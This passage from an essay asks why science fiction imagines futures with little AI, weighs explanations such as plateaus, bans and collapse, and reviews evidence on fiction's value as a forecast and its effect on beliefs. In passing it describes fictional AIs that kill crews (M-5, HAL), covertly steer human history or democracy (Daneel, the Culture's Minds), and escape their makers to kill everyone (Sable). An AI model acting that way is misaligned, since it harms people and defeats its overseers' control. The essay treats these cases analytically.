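If this is because the machines can't do any better, their ability has to stop within a very narrow range. C-3PO is fluent in more than six million forms of communication, which no person could learn in a lifetime, yet nobody asks a droid to plan the war. R2-D2 can repair a fighter in the middle of a battle, but Luke Skywalker does the shooting. At the climax of the first film, Luke turns off his targeting computer and aims better without it because he has the Force. The Force gives people an ability that the machines lack, as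 the spice does in *Dune*. Machine ability also has to stay within this narrow range for a very long time, since the old Republic lasted more than a thousand generations.

Like C-3PO, present machines are much better at using language than at climbing stairs. But in the fields where machines have reached human level, they have kept improving. Chess engines, for example, went far past the best players. The fiction has to assume a limit that holds for every machine, in every species' laboratories, for 25,000 years, which is close to assuming another law of nature.

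*Star Trek* itself sometimes ignores the limit. In "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), an engineer asks the ship's computer for an opponent in a detective game who could defeat Data, the crew's android. The computer creates one, and he turns out to be conscious. The same computer could presumably outplan an admiral, but later episodes rarely address this. In "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), Starfleet lets a machine replace most of a ship's crew in a war game. The machine kills everyone aboard another ship, and Starfleet goes back to human captains. Such an accident might well stop a real navy from using these machines for a decade, but it would stop the navy for a century only if none of its enemies got the same machine to work.

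A more believable assumption is that machines could do more but people choose not to let them. Machines would then have a large role without control. *Star Trek* fits this quite well, since machines make the food, cure most diseases and steer the ship.

Vinge doubted that such an arrangement could last. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more our tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that rules strict enough to keep a machine obedient, such as Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots, would make it less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. But competition could instead favour obedience, at least while people are the buyers, because a machine that ignores its instructions is worth less to them however clever it is.

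### A plateau that an author worked out

Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is the most careful novel about technology that stops improving. *A Finite Future* (2011) calls it very unusual for a big space adventure, because ships never exceed the speed of light and technological progress has a limit. Much of the book follows Pham Nuwen as he builds a trading culture across many star systems. Civilisations on the planets rise and collapse between the traders' visits. The software on the traders' ships is thousands of years old, and programmers spend much of their time searching it for code they can use.

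The novel assumes that hardware keeps improving but nobody learns to organise it into a superior mind. Vinge thought this was the strongest argument against the Singularity, and he half-jokingly proposed a law that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If a thousandfold improvement in chips adds three units of usefulness, a millionfold improvement adds only six. Even under this law, hardware that doubled in power every two years would add the same amount of usefulness every decade, which could add up to a great deal over centuries, so a real plateau also requires the hardware to stop improving.

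*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes how the Singularity might fail to occur. Companies try to automate huge systems and fail so badly that they have to abandon the projects. Nobody can use more powerful chips, so demand for them falls and manufacturers stop improving them, though no physical barrier prevents it. Research that depends on better computers slows too. Vinge called this the Age of Failed Dreams, and imagined elderly programmers in the care homes of 2040 asking where the Singularity had gone.

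This assumption has the merit of being testable, and so far there are no signs of a plateau. Demand for AI chips is still growing, and software that learns from examples has done much of what nobody could program by hand. A plateau could still come at a higher level. Weak links would create an economic plateau, in which machines keep improving but total output barely rises as a result. But even a plateau that started now would come too late for fiction with little AI, because machines already prove theorems and diagnose diseases.

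The novel also gives a reason to doubt that demand for machine intelligence would disappear if machines fell short. Its villains infect people with a controlled disease that makes them obsessive specialists, and use them as components in place of software. These slaves translate, pilot and analyse with more attention than any free person could sustain.

### Machines out of sight

An author can also leave the machines in the world and say little about them. *The Expanse*, a series of novels and a television show set in the solar system some 300 years from now, has no robot characters. Daniel Abraham and Ty Franck, who write the novels as James S. A. Corey, answered a question about this on Reddit in 2017. *Why The Expanse Doesn't Focus on AI or Robotics* quotes them as saying that they have "uncommented automation". They avoid self-aware machines because they both find the idea boring and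 "Humans are far more interesting."

Machines in *The Expanse* probably do a larger share of the work than machines do today. The entertainment site CBR lists medical bays that diagnose and operate on patients, and gunships that plot their own courses, aim their own weapons and at times fly themselves. On Earth, billions of people live on a government allowance called Basic because there is no work for them.

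The weak point is the asteroid belt, where poor families known as Belters do dangerous manual work in mines and on ships. CBR suggests that with so many people to exploit, nobody had much reason to build humanlike machines, though it acknowledges that nothing in the novels shows that the authors intended this. This only partly explains the lack of robots, because air, water and food are expensive on an asteroid, so even a miner on starvation wages isn't cheap. The story also has to assume that robots, which are poor at physical work now, will remain so for another three centuries, which is a long time for so little progress.

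In Asimov's later Foundation books, a robot called R. Daneel Olivaw secretly guides human history. *Foundation and Earth* (1986) reveals that he has done so for about twenty thousand years, and in *Prelude to Foundation* (1988) he serves as the Emperor's first minister while everyone takes him for a man. People do almost all the work of the Galaxy while a machine has a large share of the control, which reverses the usual arrangement.

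A single robot like Daneel could plausibly stay hidden, because it needs little power and can pass for a person. A large population of machines could not hide, because they would need power stations and factories and would give off heat. In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, Vinge said that the Singularity would be "very obvious". It is harder to believe that nobody else, on millions of planets over two hundred centuries, built a robot as good as Daneel.

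### Collapse

Vinge also used disaster to keep technology at a level he could describe. In a 2003 interview, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that an "incredibly big disaster" lets a writer mix old and new technology freely. He also took disaster seriously outside fiction. In *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview with Reason, he ranked physical disasters, especially nuclear war between states, as the most likely thing to prevent the Singularity. He thought it less likely that people would never figure out how to connect the parts, and even less likely that the brain was far more powerful than anyone had estimated.

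A collapse would have to reach everywhere, because one surviving industrial country could continue the work. It would also have to last, and Vinge doubted that it would. He told Lightspeed that survivors would know what was possible, unlike their ancestors, who had gone tens of thousands of years without knowing. Ruined cities would be richer sources of metal than most mines, though fossil fuels would be scarce. He had come to agree with the novelist David Weber that, if anyone survived, some places would return to the technology of 1800 to 1900 within a lifetime. This seems optimistic, since a steam engine needs fuel and many people with different skills, but even a recovery ten times slower would take less than a thousand years.

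Walter M. Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959) follows such a recovery. After a nuclear war, mobs kill scientists and burn books, and monks in the American desert preserve a few technical papers that they can't understand. About eighteen centuries later, people have built starships and regained nuclear weapons, and they destroy themselves a second time. The last abbot has a dictation machine, so computers are returning even in this novel.

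A story set thousands of years ahead therefore needs repeated disasters. Vinge called this future the Wheel of Time and thought it much more plausible than a long, peaceful golden age. But every collapse has to come before AGI is built. As another illustration, suppose that recovery takes 300 years and that each new civilisation has an even chance of collapsing before it builds AGI. Three thousand years without AGI then requires about ten such collapses in a row, which has a chance of roughly one in a thousand.

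Collapse is also a weaker explanation for the lack of AI in an empire with starships than in a farming village. Spacecraft and computers developed together, and a society that recovered one would probably be close to recovering the other. A disaster that destroyed only electronics would suit such a story better. In a 2005 talk, Vinge discusses a fault or attack that disables semiconductors everywhere, and recommends encouraging hobbyists who can build things without them. Such a disaster would delay machine intelligence only until somebody made chips again.

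### No reason given

Asimov's first Foundation stories have no intelligent machines. The Galactic Empire has lasted twelve thousand years and covers millions of planets. More than forty billion people live on its capital, Trantor, and nearly all of them work in administration. Hari Seldon predicts the Empire's fall with a mathematical science of history, using a calculator pad for the calculations.

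Asimov left robots out of "Foundation" and did not explain their absence there, though he had already written about thinking machines. *Astounding* published his robot story "Runaround" in March 1942 and "Foundation" in May. Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) observes that Asimov modelled "Foundation" on the fall of the Roman Empire, and that *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* also borrowed from Rome. It objects that people in all these futures face political problems from our distant past.

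A story that gives no reason for having little AI is only as plausible as the best reason a reader can supply. A good reason is hard to find for Trantor, where forty billion officials read, write and file. People automated that sort of work first, so something must have kept the Empire's offices human for more than twice as long as writing has existed. The later books reveal a hidden robot, Daneel, but one robot doesn't explain why there are no office machines.

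### The Culture

Moore and *The Expanse*'s James S. A. Corey both say they limited the role of machines so that people would matter to the story. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks instead gave machines a large role. His novels about the Culture, published from 1987 to 2012, describe a civilisation in which AIs called Minds run almost everything. Banks's essay *A few notes on The Culture* describes it as a loose federation that seven or eight humanoid species formed about nine thousand years ago. Most of its citizens live on Orbitals, enormous rings in space, or on giant ships. They have no need to work, no money and hardly any illness, and they usually live for several centuries.

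Banks also thought about how such machines would change ordinary institutions. The Culture, for example, doesn't need prisons, because anyone who commits a serious enough crime gets a "slap drone", a small robot that follows them to make sure they don't do it again. Sci Phi Journal praises this as an example of technology producing a new society instead of decorating an old one.

People still have plenty to do in Banks's Culture novels. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Minds send a bored champion of board games to an empire where the winner of a complicated game becomes emperor. *Use of Weapons* (1990) is about a mercenary who does the Culture's dirty work and can't escape his past. The hero of *Consider Phlebas* (1987) fights against the Culture in a great war because he hates the idea of living under machines. Giving machines so large a role did limit Banks, who set many of his stories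 on the edges of the Culture, where life is harder. Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, notes that the protagonists of *Excession* (1996) are machines and the humans are secondary to their plot. *Excession* is one of the best-liked books in the series.

It is doubtful that the Culture's humans have control. They voted on going to war, but according to *The Culture* few other biological beings take part in important decisions, and several characters suspect that the Minds quietly manage the democracy. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* calls the Culture a liberal utopia with "dark places". Machines do most of the work and make most of the decisions, and nearly everyone is better off as a result.

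The Culture also depends on the Minds staying kind for a very long time. If the yearly chance of their turning against people or losing interest in them were constant, it would have to be below about 0.008% to give even odds of nine thousand good years. That is almost as strict as the condition on *Dune*'s ban. Both a happy future under machines and a human future without them need some arrangement to last far longer than any government has.

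### Which assumptions are live possibilities

The table puts the assumptions in order, with the most plausible first.

| Assumption | Could it hold for a century? | Could it hold for a thousand years? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are everywhere, but the story ignores them | Yes | Yes |
| Machines do the work and people keep control | Yes | Perhaps, if people can still manage without the machines |
| A ban | Possibly | Only with a single lasting enforcer or a taboo that hardens |
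| Collapse | Possibly | Only if it keeps happening at the right time |
| Machines can't get past the level of tools | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| A law of nature forbids better minds | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |

The ranking of the middle two explanations, collapse and a ban, depends on the story. Collapse better explains a future with no AI and little other advanced technology, and Vinge may be right that it is the most likely way for progress to end. A ban better explains a future with starships, because it can remove AI and leave other technologies in place.

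The first two assumptions are the easiest to believe, but neither describes a future with little AI. In both, machines do a great deal, and people either keep command of the ship or are simply the characters the author chose to focus on. Only a ban or a collapse could plausibly keep machine intelligence limited for centuries. An author who wants people to fly their own starships in the year 2400, with no computer more capable than a pocket calculator on board, is therefore writing about a society that gave up AI or lost it, even if the story never mentions how.

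## How reliable science fiction is as a forecast

Human-run futures with little AI are so common in science fiction that they can look like a consensus. Many of the writers knew a lot of science, so readers may suspect that they also knew something about the future. To judge whether they did, we need to consider why they wrote such stories and how accurate their other predictions were.

### Fictional evidence

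Generalising from fictional evidence means drawing conclusions about the real world from events that an author invented and selected for a story. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, described the mistake in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. They treated the films like historical cases, though hardly any of them took the films for prophecies. They would point out that a very clever machine had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if this had happened on another planet.

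Yudkowsky admits making the same mistake. Someone had suggested that linking brains to computers would not make people much cleverer, citing a technologically advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the traveller had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of someone who had never existed. The novel is evidence only that Vinge chose to write the character that way, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with his best forecast.

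A forecaster can say "I don't know" or spread the probability over several outcomes, but a novelist has to pick one. Yudkowsky parodies a story told in probabilities, in which the hero's weapon has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword and a 20% chance of being an iron crowbar. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a future depends on ten independent details, each with a 70% chance, the chance that all ten come true is less than 3%. Yet in 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed account more likely than a bare one.

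Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described a related error that he called good-story bias. People overestimate the chance of outcomes that make good stories, because they have seen them so often that they feel realistic, and underestimate the chance of outcomes that don't. For example, films rarely show humanity going extinct suddenly, with no warning and no successors. Bostrom wrote that this may be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but wouldn't be much fun to watch. He suggested correcting for the bias by giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones.

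*Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* compares the film *Contagion* (2011) with the Covid pandemic nine years later, which gives a rough check on fiction as a forecast. The film's virus kills 25% to 30% of the people it infects, often within two days, and society nearly collapses. Covid killed at most about 1% of infected people under 70, usually after two weeks or more, and society did not come close to collapse, though shops ran short of toilet paper. The essay suggests being a little more sceptical of any prediction that would make a good film, would mean living through unusually eventful times, and is due within three or four decades. A little extra scepticism is about right, because a prediction in 1950 that people would walk on the Moon by 1970 would have met all three conditions and been correct.

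### Why plots leave machines out

Audiences mostly want to follow people with something to lose, which is why *Battlestar Galactica* and *The Expanse* limit the role of machines. When *Star Trek* gives a machine a leading part, as with the holographic doctor in *Voyager*, the character has human traits such as vanity, loneliness and a love of opera.

It is also hard to write a mind cleverer than one's own, as Vinge found. An author can partly get round this by spending a month on a plan that a character makes in a second, and then arranging for it to work. Arthur Conan Doyle made Sherlock Holmes look brilliant by knowing the solution before Holmes did. This method works for one unusually clever person, but it helps little with a civilisation of a billion superhuman minds. The author would have to think of what those minds invent and want, so it is much easier to leave them out.

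Writers also inherit settings from one another. In 1995 the novelists Greg Bear, Gregory Benford and David Brin signed contracts to write new Foundation novels, which they discussed in *Building on Isaac Asimov’s Foundation* (1997). Brin asked why Asimov's books mention no robots for fifteen thousand years "when they were so easy to make on primitive Earth". The new novels had to be faithful to events in the old ones, so Brin and Benford worked out a rigid class system that would prevent anyone from inventing robots again. Novelists in the 1990s thus had to explain something Asimov had left out of a magazine story in 1942. Benford thought the genre should work this way, and called genres "continuing conversations".

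Asimov said later that he filled the Galaxy of his Foundation stories with humans and no aliens partly to avoid arguments with his editor, John W. Campbell, who liked humans to come out on top. The stories' lack of robots is no more evidence about who will do the work in 2400 than their lack of aliens is evidence about life in the Galaxy, because an author's or editor's taste in plots has no connection with either.

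### How much one story should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that people will still run civilisation in 2400, and then reads a novel in which they do. Suppose also that authors write human-run futures 90% of the time if the real future will be human-run, and 85% of the time if it will not. Nobody has measured these rates, so they serve only as an example. The reader's new belief should be

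(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.85) ≈ 0.31

The numerator is the probability that the future is human-run and the author writes it that way. The denominator adds the probability that the author writes the same story and is wrong. Belief in a human-run future rises only from 30% to about 31%, because the author would probably have written the story either way.

Authors read each other, so novels of this kind are not independent evidence. A hundred that borrow their empire from Asimov may provide little more evidence than one. If each were independent, ten in a row would raise the belief to 43%, and a hundred would raise it to 99%.

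A story in which machines run things is slightly stronger evidence. At the same rates, authors write one 10% of the time if people will stay in charge and 15% of the time if they won't, so the reader's 30% probability that people will stay in charge should fall to 22%. One of Banks's Culture novels is therefore stronger evidence than another novel about a human empire. Even this may overstate its value as evidence, since an author might choose machine rulers mainly to stand out.

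Fiction would be more informative if the gap between the two rates were wider. If authors wrote human-run futures 90% of the time when such a future was coming and only 30% of the time otherwise, reading one such novel would raise a reader's estimate of that future's probability from 30% to 56%. Authors would need good evidence about the future and would have to base their plots on it. They could help by deciding what the future world is like before looking for a story, and by publishing separately which parts they expect and how confident they are. Forecasters wrote the scenario *AI 2027* roughly in this way and published their estimates alongside it. Most novelists have no reason to do the same, because readers don't buy novels to get probability estimates.

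### The writers' own predictions

Some science fiction writers have also made straightforward predictions in essays and interviews, which are easier to score. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) scores those of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the best-known science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had asked the consultancy Arb Research to do the work. He chose these three because they were famous for entertaining people rather than for being right.

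Arb gathered 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions about technology. Contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous, counting near misses as ambiguous. They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. The figures below, from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, cover predictions for at least 30 years ahead. The last column counts ambiguous predictions as wrong.

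| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous | Hit rate on difficult predictions | Hit rate if ambiguous count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% | 28% |

Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad, and called the overall record "fine". Leech thought the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". A firmer judgment is hard because nobody knows how well an ordinary well-informed person of the time would have scored. Getting half right is excellent if the predictions were surprising but poor if they were obvious. Clarke did better on the difficult predictions than on the rest, which may mean that he had insight or that the difficulty ratings weren't very good. Only 24 of his difficult predictions had a clear result.

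Several things suggest these scores are too high. One entry that Arb marked as right was mostly questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting. Until a reader objected, Arb also gave Heinlein credit for predicting that an electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. The choice of writers may also have raised the scores, since readers might have stopped buying Asimov's books if his ideas about the future had aged badly.

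Professional futurists do much worse if a prediction counts only when it came true as written. By that standard, about 7% of the predictions in a well-known list by the inventor Ray Kurzweil were right, and about 3% of those by the physicist Michio Kaku. They tended to take one big idea, such as exponential growth, and apply it to fields they knew little about. People with detailed knowledge have done better. In the 1990s, for example, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives wrote memos that correctly predicted much of the internet's effect on their business. The futurists' percentages aren't comparable with Arb's, because the scoring was much stricter, but they are a good reason not to treat "half right" as normal.

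Karnofsky has a stake in the answer because he believes that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics of that view often say that nobody can predict so far ahead. His conclusion is modest enough to withstand most of the objections, since he only needs such predictions to be better than worthless. But accuracy seems to fall over longer time spans. According to Karnofsky's summary of two earlier projects, Kurzweil's 1999 predictions were right about as often as wrong after ten years, but wrong almost three times as often as right after twenty. Nobody has scored a large set of predictions made several centuries ahead.

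Arb took no predictions from fiction, so its results cover only what these writers predicted when they were trying to be right. Their stories could be much less accurate. Forecasts and fiction differ considerably on the role of machines. Clarke said on the BBC in 1964 that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future would be machines, but in his novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973), set in the 2130s, a human crew explores an alien spaceship, with trained chimpanzees to do the housework.

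### Asimov's essay and his stories

The difference is even clearer in Asimov's work. In *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014*, Asimov (1964) set out to predict life fifty years later. He correctly expected robots to be "neither common nor very good". He also expected engineers to be working hard on cars with "robot-brains" that could drive themselves to a chosen destination, and people to read documents on their telephone screens. Both were happening by 2014.

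He was much less accurate about how machines would affect people. He thought that by 2014 machines would do almost every routine job better than any person, and that humanity would have become "largely a race of machine tenders". He expected boredom to be so widespread that psychiatry would be the most important branch of medicine. The date was far too early, and machines still haven't taken over routine jobs such as cleaning hotel rooms. He also expected colonies on the Moon, cities under the sea and cars that floated on jets of air.

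The predictions in this essay have also been judged generously. Scientific American (2014) credited Asimov with predicting the widespread use of nuclear power. But he had said that nuclear plants would supply well over half of humanity's power needs, and in 2014 they produced about 11% of the world's electricity.

When Asimov tried to predict, he overestimated how soon machines would take over the work. His Foundation stories, set many thousands of years later and without intelligent machines, instead made computing too primitive. A writer who reread the books for Reactor found their computers "hilarious" and pointed out that people plan trips through hyperspace with slide rules. Engineers replaced slide rules with pocket calculators in the 1970s, about thirty years after the first of these stories appeared.

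Asimov's early Foundation stories lack computers because he had scarcely heard of such machines, not because he had thought about them and concluded that they would fail. His account, *The Story Behind the "Foundation"* (1986), begins in August 1941, when he was a 21-year-old chemistry student on his way to see Campbell. ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, was more than four years from completion. Hari Seldon's calculator appears in the opening section, which Asimov wrote last. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he told NASA in 1985 that he had put this "pocket computer" into the story in 1950, by which time computers had been in the news for several years.

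Writers today know about AI, so leaving it out of a story is deliberate, but they may do it for the sake of the plot. An interview with a novelist is therefore better evidence of what they expect to happen than the amount of AI in their novels.

### The defence that fiction does not predict

Many writers would object to this scoring. Ursula K. Le Guin wrote in a 1976 introduction to her novel *The Left Hand of Darkness* that science fiction "is not predictive; it is descriptive". She compared the novel to a thought experiment in physics. She imagined people with no fixed sex to examine men and women as they are now, not to predict that humans would evolve that way. Asimov also denied any gift for prophecy. According to Big Issue, he liked to recall his story "Everest", in which he predicted that nobody would ever climb the mountain. A magazine published it seven months after Edmund Hillary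 and Tenzing Norgay reached the top.

This is a good defence of the authors. *Dune* can offer insight into people who let machines, or the owners of machines, think for them, even if nobody ever bans a computer. But if Herbert wasn't trying to predict the role of machines, his novel can't be used as evidence of what that role will be.

Stories can also be useful as scenarios, which planners use to prepare for several possible futures without relying on any one of them. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell wrote contrasting scenarios for the oil market, including one in which the producing countries forced prices up. By most accounts, this helped Shell's managers react faster than their competitors when the producing countries did so in 1973. *Contagion* was useful in a similar way despite its exaggerations. Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the Covid pandemic,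 said that the film's scramble for vaccine had influenced his decision to order enough for everyone.

A set of scenarios should vary in whatever the planners are most unsure about. Shell's scenarios, for example, differed on the price of oil. Space adventures with human crews and simple computers may vary in many other ways, but the role of machines in them is almost fixed. They might help someone think about how an empire could govern planets that are months apart. Someone thinking about AI also needs Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, stories in which machines fail, and a few dull futures, which are hard to sell as fiction.

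### Robot uprisings and normal futures

Fiction that exaggerates AI is also weak evidence about the future. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer in the year 2001 holds conversations, reads lips and murders most of its crew. Fiction has used robot rebellions for drama since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". The drama needs an enemy strong enough to be frightening but weak enough for people to fight. As *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* points out, the AI in *The Matrix* neither looks after people properly nor destroys them at once, because either would spoil the story. Writers would tell stories about robot wars whether or not one was coming, so these stories should hardly make a reader more worried.

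A danger's appearance in science fiction is no reason to worry less about it, either. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), and although his bombs burned for days instead of exploding all at once, he had the basic idea. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a real one. If Roosevelt had read Wells and dismissed the letter as science fiction, he would have made a serious mistake. But Wells is the example people remember, and nobody keeps a list of the fictional weapons that were never built, so his success doesn't show how often science fiction is right.

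Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of strangeness by arguing that believing in a "normal" future seems to require believing that machines will never surpass human intelligence, which they consider the less plausible view. They are largely right about the year 2400, since only something as unusual as a lasting ban or repeated collapses would stop machines from surpassing us by then.

The argument is weaker for the next few decades, when slow adoption could keep most of life recognisable even if machines became very clever. It also doesn't establish the claim in the book's title, because the future could be strange without everyone dying. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers and eventually kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as an illustration and don't claim that events will happen that way. Its details deserve the caution that Yudkowsky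 recommended in 2007.

Good-story bias makes people overestimate the likelihood of both a human empire and a robot war, and underestimate that of futures with no heroes or battles. In one such future, machines do nearly all the work, pensions are paid on time and parliament approves every law its software drafts. Bostrom's advice would be to take that future more seriously than intuition suggests, although its dullness doesn't mean it will happen.

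## Whether fiction changes what readers expect

A poor forecast in a novel does no harm if nobody believes it. Experiments since the 1990s have found that readers often let a story's claims affect their beliefs about the world, at least on small facts, even though they know that novelists make things up. There is much less evidence that fiction changes broad expectations, such as who will do the work in 2400.

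### False facts in stories

Fiction can make readers more inclined to accept claims its characters make, but there is little reason to think that a distant setting adds to the effect. In 1997 the psychologists Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis had students read a story whose characters made unsupported claims in conversation, some of them plainly false. The students became more inclined to accept the claims only if the story took place at a university other than their own. This could mean that people check claims in familiar settings and trust them in unfamiliar ones, which would make stories set in the far future especially persuasive. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (Wheeler, Green and Brock, 1999) reports three repeats of the experiment, in which students also came to accept the claims but the location of the story made no difference.

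Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories containing correct and incorrect facts and then take a general-knowledge test. Readers took wrong answers from the stories, including ones other people rarely gave, and did so more often after reading a story repeatedly. They knew they were using the stories, yet they became more convinced they had known these "facts" beforehand. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, warned students that the stories contained errors, but the students relied on them just as much. Easier stories didn't help either. Students did better, though still not perfectly, when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error.

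The effect may grow as readers forget where they came across a claim. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives*, Appel and Richter (2007) gave 58 people in Cologne a 19-page story about a kidnapping, while 23 others read an unrelated story. The kidnapping story contained eight true claims and eight false ones, including one that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Half the readers rated the claims immediately and half rated them two weeks later. On a nine-point scale, people who had read a false claim agreed with the truth less than the control group did, by 0.34 points immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks.

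Appel and Richter call this a "sleeper effect", but the growth could easily be due to chance. The increase was 0.27 points, with a standard error of about 0.18, and different people answered at each time. Their statistically significant result was a widening gap between false and true claims, which came partly from readers agreeing more with the true ones.

Larger reviews find small effects and no clear growth. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined 37 studies of beliefs, with 7,376 people, and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that fit it. With groups of equal size, that is a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen person who had read a story would hold a belief closer to it than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 60% of the time. The paper's evidence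 on whether fiction and true stories differ in their effects was mixed.

Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, looked at 14 studies that compared stories with other messages, such as brochures. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and by 0.16 at follow-ups, on average two months later. They had no reliable advantage in changing beliefs, as distinct from attitudes and intentions. Stories may still change beliefs, because the messages they were compared with do so too. Nearly all these studies were about health, and writers of health stories usually want to persuade, so the results are an imperfect guide to the effects of space adventures.

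### Absorption in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, tested whether a story affects readers' beliefs more when they are more absorbed in it. Students read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall, then filled in a questionnaire about how vividly they had pictured the events and how far their minds had wandered. In the largest test of this story, with 274 students, the more absorbed half thought violence was more common than the less absorbed half did, by about 0.3 standard deviations.

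Green and Brock tested whether people who already feared violence found the story more gripping. They asked 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before the students read the story, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a further experiment, with 258 students and a gentler story about a boy and his dog, they changed absorption directly by telling some readers to look for difficult words. Readers who were less absorbed also held beliefs less like those in the story.

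Green and Brock presented the murder story as a newspaper report, a short story or a dream, and the label made almost no difference. About a third of the students in the largest test couldn't correctly say afterwards which label they had been given. When Green and Brock asked 69 readers to circle anything that rang false, the more absorbed readers circled less. Readers absorbed in a space battle may likewise not ask why a person rather than a machine is aiming the guns. But the murder story was realistic and based on a true case, whereas a galactic empire is obviously invented.

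### Imagining an event

These experiments all concern beliefs about the present. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested predictions. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict more wins.

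Other researchers have found similar effects. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, 47% of householders who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television later subscribed, compared with 20% of those who had only heard about its benefits. *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, 2023) found that people who repeatedly imagined uncertain events in their own future came to believe more strongly that those events would happen.

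Carroll's explanation, that people judge an event more likely if it comes to mind easily, is less secure than the effect itself. In *Coming to Grips With the Past*, De Brigard and colleagues asked people to imagine different outcomes for events in their own past. Imagining an outcome repeatedly made it easier to imagine but *less* plausible, perhaps because people know how the past turned out. Related research on whether people are swayed by how easily they can recall examples is also in doubt. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that journals' preference for positive results could account for all 200 significant findings in one review, and notes that the only replication with a plan registered in advance found no support. Imagining an event might instead make it seem more likely because people think of ways it could happen, or because they guess what the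 experimenter wants.

A story's plot is a poor guide to what its audience will conclude, and a vivid story can even make the events it shows seem less likely. In 2006 Thomas Lowe and colleagues reported on British audiences for *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a film in which climate change brings on an ice age within days. Viewers came out more worried about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people readier to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to what many people had assumed, it did not reduce their trust in politics.

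### Science fiction and opinions about AI

Fewer experiments have tested fiction about machines. In one, people who watched a feature film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer idea afterwards of what such robots are than people who watched a different film. This is some evidence that films can shape how people think about machines, but not that they change people's forecasts.

In Good Authority, a political science publication, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe their study of opinions about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Their survey found that people who had seen more films about armed AI were more opposed to the weapons, but Young and Carpenter did not control who saw the films. They also ran an experiment, mentioning well-known science fiction films to some people, chosen at random, before asking for their opinions.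 This strengthened the opposition of those who had seen the most films about armed AI. The experiment shows that reminding people of films can influence a political opinion, but not that the films created it.

Surveys show that many people connect AI with fiction. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) questioned a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain for *Scary Robots*. Only 42% could give a plausible definition of AI, and 25% thought it meant robots. Karim Nader and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans. Those who considered films and television realistic about AI were more likely to picture it as an emotional partner or a robot that brings about the apocalypse than as something that takes jobs or spies on people.

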